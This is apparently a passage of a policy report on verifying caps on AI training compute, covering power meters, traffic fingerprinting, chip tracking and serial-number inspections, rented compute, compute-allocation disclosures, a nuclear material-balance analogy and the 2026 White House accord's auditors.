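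*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the feasibility of this kind of accounting as medium, with less than a year of preparation, but Ansari places the cryptographic records that would support it in the research stage. These assessments conflict less than they appear to, because a cooperative operator could let inspectors repeat its work fairly soon, while a method meant to withstand a hostile government needs much more testing.

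### Recording what enters and leaves

A data centre is of little use to its owner unless information can get in and out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) presents a design for a device that would sit on every data connection between a cluster and the outside world. The device computes a hash of all the data passing through, a short code that changes if the data is altered and can't be used to reconstruct it. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.

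Later, the verifier can pick some of the hashes and ask for the data behind them. The operator delivers it to a secure facility, where trusted chips repeat the declared computation and check that it produces the recorded output. By the sampling formula above, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreports one record in a thousand, regardless of the volume of traffic.

The design is attractive mainly because the two sides don't have to agree on a trustworthy processor. Simple optical splitters divide the light in the fibre, so the operator can see every hash sent to the verifier and confirm that nothing else is sent, but can't interfere. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about a few months' pay for a small team of engineers, plus fairly cheap parts. They have published a specification but have not built the device.

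The recording is meant to ensure that the results of undeclared work can't leave the site. It doesn't measure how much the chips computed, and the verifier learns the amount of declared work only by repeating it. The plan assumes that someone monitors the building closely enough to guarantee that all traffic passes through the device, and the researchers leave that monitoring and the secure facility to others.

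Recording the traffic between chips inside the cluster would show much more of the computation. But Baker and colleagues point out that each connection carries 100 gigabytes to one terabyte a second, which would fill a one-terabyte drive within seconds, so the device could keep only a sample. Confirming from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared program is, in their words, "an unsolved problem".

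### How ready each measure is

| Measure | Kind of work | Amount | What the verifier must trust | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity meter | Only roughly | Only within a wide range | The meter | Usable now for coarse detection |
| Current sensor on each chip | Yes, in one laboratory test | No | The sensor and the reference recording | Tested on one chip |
| Counters on the chip | Yes, if receipts describe the work | Yes | The AI chip, its designer and its manufacturer | Basic counters exist, secure ones need years |
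| Repeating a sample | Yes, for declared work | Yes, for declared work | The chips that repeat the work | Limited experiments |
| Recording outside traffic | Yes, after repeating the work | Only by repeating the work | Its own recording equipment and the monitoring of the building | Design only |

Baker and colleagues describe the approaches in their paper as largely independent, so that if one fails the others still work. The measures discussed here depend on one another more than that suggests. The calculation from power readings assumes that the declared work took place, which the verifier would have to confirm by repeating some of it, and the traffic records are of little use until trusted chips replay them. If the two sides couldn't agree on how to secure those chips, or couldn't get the repeated work to match, they would lose most of the value of the power meter and the traffic recorder.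 Secure counters could work without the trusted chips, but would take the longest to install.

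## Accounting for all the chips and all their use

Even a perfect meter at one data centre can't verify a cap on training compute, because developers can split a run across several sites and the verifier may not know about all of them. The cap applies to the sum:

total for the model = operations at known sites + operations at sites the verifier doesn't know about

The meter contributes only to the first term.

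Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, divides the problem in much the same way. Auditors have to check that the operator used the compute they can see as it claims, and that it has no other compute hidden from them. Lifland, of the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, wrote about how companies could prove that they were slowing down, but a verifier of a treaty cap would have the same two tasks.

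A ban on training also requires a search for hidden chips. Under a cap, though, the verifier has to add the possible errors from both tasks to the number the developer declared. It can be sure that the developer complied only if

declared operations + the most that records at known sites could have left out + the most that hidden chips could have added < cap

Under a cap of 10^24 operations, the verifier can clear a developer who declares 2 × 10^23 even if the possible errors add up to 7 × 10^23. If the developer declares 9 × 10^23, the possible errors have to add up to less than 10^23.

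### Finding the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten break the search for hidden compute into two sub-problems. Inspectors must make sure that new chips go only to monitored sites, and must find existing chips elsewhere. A third sub-problem, keeping monitored sites from breaking the agreement, corresponds to Lifland's check on visible compute.

New chips are easier to control because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced logic chips. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored building, and governments could halt production at any factory that inspectors couldn't track. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work with today's supply chain. Under a lower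 cap, a violator would need to steal fewer chips in transit, but inspectors would be tracking every chip anyway.

Existing chips are harder to account for. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the AI industry, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them, but only about 3 million, or 15%, to the buildings that house them. Knowing the owner still helps, because an inspector can ask the owner where the chips are.

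Epoch catalogued large data centres from public documents and satellite images, but it wasn't looking for hidden chips. A government that could demand records would find many more data centres. Of the 4.5 million chips Epoch couldn't trace to a company, it attributes about 1.1 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace much of this remainder too, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that figure as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

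If each of those million chips were as fast as an H100, together they could pass 10^24 operations in 17 minutes and 10^27 in under 12 days. A cluster of that size would draw about a gigawatt, as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, so it would be extremely hard to hide. Hiding a few thousand chips would be much more realistic.

Verifiers might need only one thorough search for hidden chips. States would declare most of their chips when they joined the agreement, and if inspectors tracked every new chip from then on, the hidden stock could not grow.

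### Why the search gets harder as the cap falls

A lower cap takes fewer chips to break. The number that would reach it in one year, running at peak speed, is

chips = cap / (10^15 operations per second × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds)

| Cap on one run | Chips needed to reach it in a year | Approximate power | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 31,700 | 32 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers |
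| 10^25 FLOP | 320 | 0.3 megawatts | Cooling equipment like that of many other buildings |
| 10^24 FLOP | 32 | 0.03 megawatts | Almost nothing, since 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container |

At half of peak speed, which is common in training, a developer would need twice as many chips.

Analysts find data centres in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. Ten thousand H100-equivalents fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but they give off so much heat that they need cooling towers or very large chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside a building that small stands out. A data centre with only 1,000 chips can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets.

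In one test, a computer program that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten base their estimate of what satellites can find on this single analysis, and acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has recommended that US intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor other countries' AI compute without their cooperation.

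The number of buildings to check also rises steeply as the size threshold falls. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Electricity records don't narrow the search much at the smaller size, because millions of ordinary commercial customers draw about as much. Seismologists have a similar problem telling small nuclear tests from earthquakes.

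This all assumes that the owner isn't trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A site in the upper part of that range could exceed even a cap of 10^27 within a year, so a high cap makes the search easier but doesn't ensure that inspectors would find every site able to break it.

### Checking serial numbers

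Once inspectors know about a building, they can count the chips in it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, could do this for chips sold abroad. Inspectors would visit a data centre, read the serial numbers on a random sample of chips and compare them with the list of chips that should be there.

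Inspectors have to check a fairly large sample of chips. Suppose the owner has moved 100 chips out of a site that should hold 10,000. If inspectors check 30 chips at random, they have a 26% chance of finding at least one missing, and they need to check about 300 for a 95% chance. The 100 missing chips could perform 10^24 operations in about four months at peak speed.

Inspectors also need a reliable list of chips. BIS knows how many chips exporters have shipped to each customer, but not how many each customer has now, and its general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs. Only a special category of approved data centres has to keep such logs and report twice a year.

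Inspectors can be deceived even when they check serial numbers. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for servers already shipped to China. During an inspection, one of the defendants allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that the company being inspected submit its representatives' names and credentials beforehand. Inspectors should then check the people present against that list, look for signs of tampering on the labels and test whether the equipment works.

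Avellar and Grunewald also discuss two newer methods and rate both as highly effective, though nobody yet uses either to enforce export controls. In one, the verifier demands at short notice that the owner send back particular chips. In the other, a trusted server sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server. Timing works only for chips that are switched on, so it is little help in locating chips in a warehouse or on a ship.

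### Rented chips

A developer can train on chips it doesn't own. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, about a fifth of China's AI compute in November 2026 came from chips that Chinese companies used remotely, many of them in Southeast Asia. Among chips suitable for training the most advanced models, the share was about a third, or the equivalent of 1.2 million H100s. A verifier who inspected every data centre in China would miss these chips. The estimates are uncertain. In April, ChinaTalk had put the overall share at more than a third, but it lowered the figure after building a new model of China's supply.

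On November 16, BIS issued a rule requiring a licence to supply chips to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute. This export control doesn't limit training, but it shows that even a small amount of rented compute can be useful. At peak speed, 760 H100s would pass 10^24 operations in 15 days.

Under a cap, a developer could also rent a modest number of chips from each of several providers. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, call splitting or altering work to avoid a rule "compute structuring". They develop a way to detect it using what cloud providers can realistically observe about their customers. But each provider sees only its own customers, so catching a developer that rents from ten would require the ten to pool their records or give them to a common auditor. Avellar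 and Grunewald propose auditing how much capacity cloud providers supply to each customer, and rate the audits' likely effectiveness as medium.

### Tracing what known chips did

The AI Futures Project has also published a detailed scheme for checking compute that auditors can see. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they divide their compute between activities, then limit the share they use to make AI more capable.

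Larsen and Dean (2026), in the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest a cap of 15% starting in January 2027. They roughly estimate that this would delay an "intelligence explosion" (a rapid acceleration of progress once AI systems do AI research) by one year. They think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent disaster, and they want governments to use it to set up something more durable. They say they are not very confident in any given detail because they published quickly.

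The cap covers research as well as large training runs. Lifland explains that if companies only delayed training runs, their researchers would keep finding better algorithms, and progress could jump when the runs resumed. A limit on the operations in a single training run would not stop this research.

**Logging.** Each company would first keep a database of all the work its chips did, measured in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of a GPU, the kind of chip most companies use for AI. For a research job, the log would include the type of chip, the time, the owner, the code and the data. It would also list any other jobs or AI agents the job started, so that auditors could trace work no person launched directly. For a customer's request, the log would show the account, the model, the amount of text and whether the company later used the exchange for training.

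Companies use several kinds of chip, so the next step is to convert all the hours into one unit, such as H100-equivalents. The conversion ratio can change whether a company appears to comply. Suppose a company has 50,000 H100s and 50,000 newer chips, each worth three H100s, and uses 11,000 of the newer chips for capabilities research. That research uses 33,000 of the company's 200,000 H100-equivalents, or 16.5%. If the company counts each newer chip as only two H100s, the share is 22,000 out of 150,000, or 14.7%, just under the cap. Dean and Larsen would therefore make companies publish their conversion ratios.

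Accounting for chips and their use gives a measure of machine time. An H100 can perform up to 3.6 × 10^18 operations in an hour, but the actual number depends on how efficiently the software uses the chip. That efficiency matters for verifying a cap on operations, but not a cap on shares of machine time.

People and AI tools would then sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Capabilities work includes training stronger models, experiments to improve algorithms, preparing training data, and running models inside the company to help with any of these. Work that improves both capability and safety counts as capabilities work. Dean and Larsen admit that the category is hard to define precisely and has many borderline cases.

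The rules for what counts towards a cap affect what companies do. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that a standard for counting compute should be hard to game and should not discourage companies from managing risks. If safety testing counted towards a cap, companies would have a reason to do less of it. Dean and Larsen leave most safety research outside their cap, which gives companies a reason to describe other work as safety research.

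The company would also estimate how much of its compute was idle, such as spare machines, broken machines and racks not yet in use. In Dean and Larsen's example, 7% is idle. For a company with 100,000 H100-equivalents, that is 7,000 chips. If they were secretly running, they could pass 10^24 operations in about 40 hours. Electricity readings could be a fairly good check on this part of the report.

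About every two weeks, the company would publish the shares, the method behind them, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve and an estimate of the error. In the example, a company that isn't holding back spends 66% of its compute on capabilities, including 2% for customer exchanges that it later trains on. After it shifts compute towards customers and safety, that share falls to 20%.

The company would also describe about 30 projects that it had classed as non-capabilities work, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. If 10% of that compute went to capabilities work, the 30 draws would very probably include at least one such project, but if the share were 1%, they would probably include none. Somebody would still have to recognise from the description that a project was capabilities work.

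Dean and Larsen want companies to publish through a channel where false reports are punished. They would start with the safety framework that California already requires from the largest developers, then move to financial disclosures or a regulation with serious penalties.

An outside auditor would check the disclosure, mainly because the company controls the software that produces the logs. Kimpson and colleagues see the same weakness in utilisation counters and other readings from the operator's own chips. An outside sensor could provide a cross-check, but it would have to be more reliable than the current clamp that Kimpson tested, which raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of honest work on a single chip. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour.

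Dean and Larsen conclude that this basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They worry most that a company could do capabilities work on outside compute or misclassify the work. They note that both can happen without anyone deciding to lie, since staff who want to meet a target may find generous ways to count. Executives could also deceive the auditors, or a group inside the company could deceive the executives.

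*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* makes a more basic objection, arguing that neither the total compute of a training run nor the split between training and inference gives much protection against secret AI development. It calls for tamper-evident records of individual jobs, along with measures against hidden ones. Dean and Larsen's scheme is closer to this than it appears, because it would also log every job and the published shares are only a summary. The proposals differ mainly in who makes the record. A company's log may be enough for a domestic auditor who can question staff and see a manager prosecuted, but a rival government would probably want records that the company couldn't rewrite.

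### What an error of 6% would allow

Dean and Larsen argue that, with additional checks, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even when companies have strong reasons to cheat, though nobody has built such a system. If they are right, what that error would let companies do depends on how the cap is written.

If the 6% is a share of all the company's compute, a company that reports 15% for capabilities research might really be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows. This would speed up its research but still leave it far below the 66% in the example. If the 6% applies only to the reported capabilities figure, the true share would be at most about 16%. A cap stated as a percentage could tolerate either error.

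A cap on the operations in one training run is much less forgiving. Over two weeks, 100,000 H100-equivalents at peak speed can perform

100,000 × 10^15 × 1.21 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10^26 operations

Six percent of that is about 7 × 10^24, or seven times the strict limit in the MIRI draft. At half of peak speed, it is still more than three times the limit. If a company put all the compute that the auditors couldn't account for into one model, running at peak speed, it would reach the proposed caps in these times:

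| Cap on one run | 6% of 100,000 H100-equivalents | 6% of 1 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 46 hours | Under 5 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 19 days | 46 hours |
| 10^27 FLOP | 5.3 years | About 6 months |

To rule out a secret run of 10^24 operations within a two-week period at the smaller company, auditors would have to account for all but 0.8% of its compute. If the company could spread the run over a year, auditors would have to account for all but 0.03%. No method proposed so far comes close to that precision by itself, and larger companies would require even more precision.

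Averaging many reports would not expose a company that hid 6% of its compute every fortnight, because the error would be a bias.

### The nuclear material balance

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with a similar problem for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert plutonium or enriched uranium from civilian plants to weapons. The operator of each plant keeps accounts of its material, and at intervals it stops to measure everything on hand. The difference between the accounts and the measurement is the "material unaccounted for":

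material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − measured closing stock

The difference is rarely zero, even when no one has diverted any material, because every measurement has some error and small amounts stick inside pipes. Inspectors therefore check whether it is larger than measurement error can explain.

A large plutonium plant can lose track of a dangerous amount of material without anyone stealing it. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms a year and measures it to within 1%, the error is 80 kilograms, ten times that amount. The 6% error in compute accounting creates the same problem, because a small percentage of a very large total can exceed a fixed limit.

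A verifier could draw up the same balance for chips, counting deliveries as additions, and sales and scrapping as removals. Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in solution because inspectors can count them one by one, as they do with sealed fuel assemblies. A missing chip is a definite discrepancy rather than a possible measurement error.

Machine time needs a second balance:

GPU-hours unaccounted for = chips × hours − logged work − recorded idle time

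A site with 10,000 H100s has 3.36 million GPU-hours available in two weeks. If its logs record 3.05 million hours of work and 250,000 of idle time, 60,000 hours, or just under 2%, are unaccounted for. At peak speed, that is enough for about 2 × 10^23 operations, a fifth of a 10^24 cap, so the missing hours from five such periods could be enough for a prohibited training run.

The accounts can balance perfectly even if a company is cheating, because secret training recorded as serving customers leaves no missing hours. This is less of a problem with plutonium, where inspectors mainly need to know how much there is and whether it is still there. An inspector who doubts last month's plutonium figures can also weigh the remaining stock again, whereas a GPU-hour can't be measured after the fact, so an auditor can only examine the records or repeat some of the work.

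### What the White House accord's auditors will check

American AI companies have already agreed to accept outside auditors, but the agreement doesn't require anyone to count chips or computation. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page White House accord. Under the accord, as the National Law Review describes it, each company should monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, including whether they could hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that these controls work, an independent outside auditor should assess whether they work as intended, and an independent board committee should oversee the results.

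Reuters later reported that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. The accord is voluntary and doesn't set qualifications for auditors, prescribe how they should test or require companies to publish the results.

Lifland argues that auditors who check safeguards also need an account of the compute, because a company could switch its safeguards off on chips the auditors don't know about. This is a good reason to add an inventory to the accord. An auditor could find that monitoring works on every training run the company has listed and still miss an unlisted one. The auditors will already be inside the companies, so having them reconcile chip purchases, serial numbers and job logs would cost less than starting a separate inspection system.

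A foreign government would have less reason to trust the result. Under the accord, a company can choose and pay its own auditor without government approval. Beijing would hardly accept such an auditor's count of OpenAI's chips as proof of treaty compliance, and Washington would not accept a similar count from a Chinese company's auditor.
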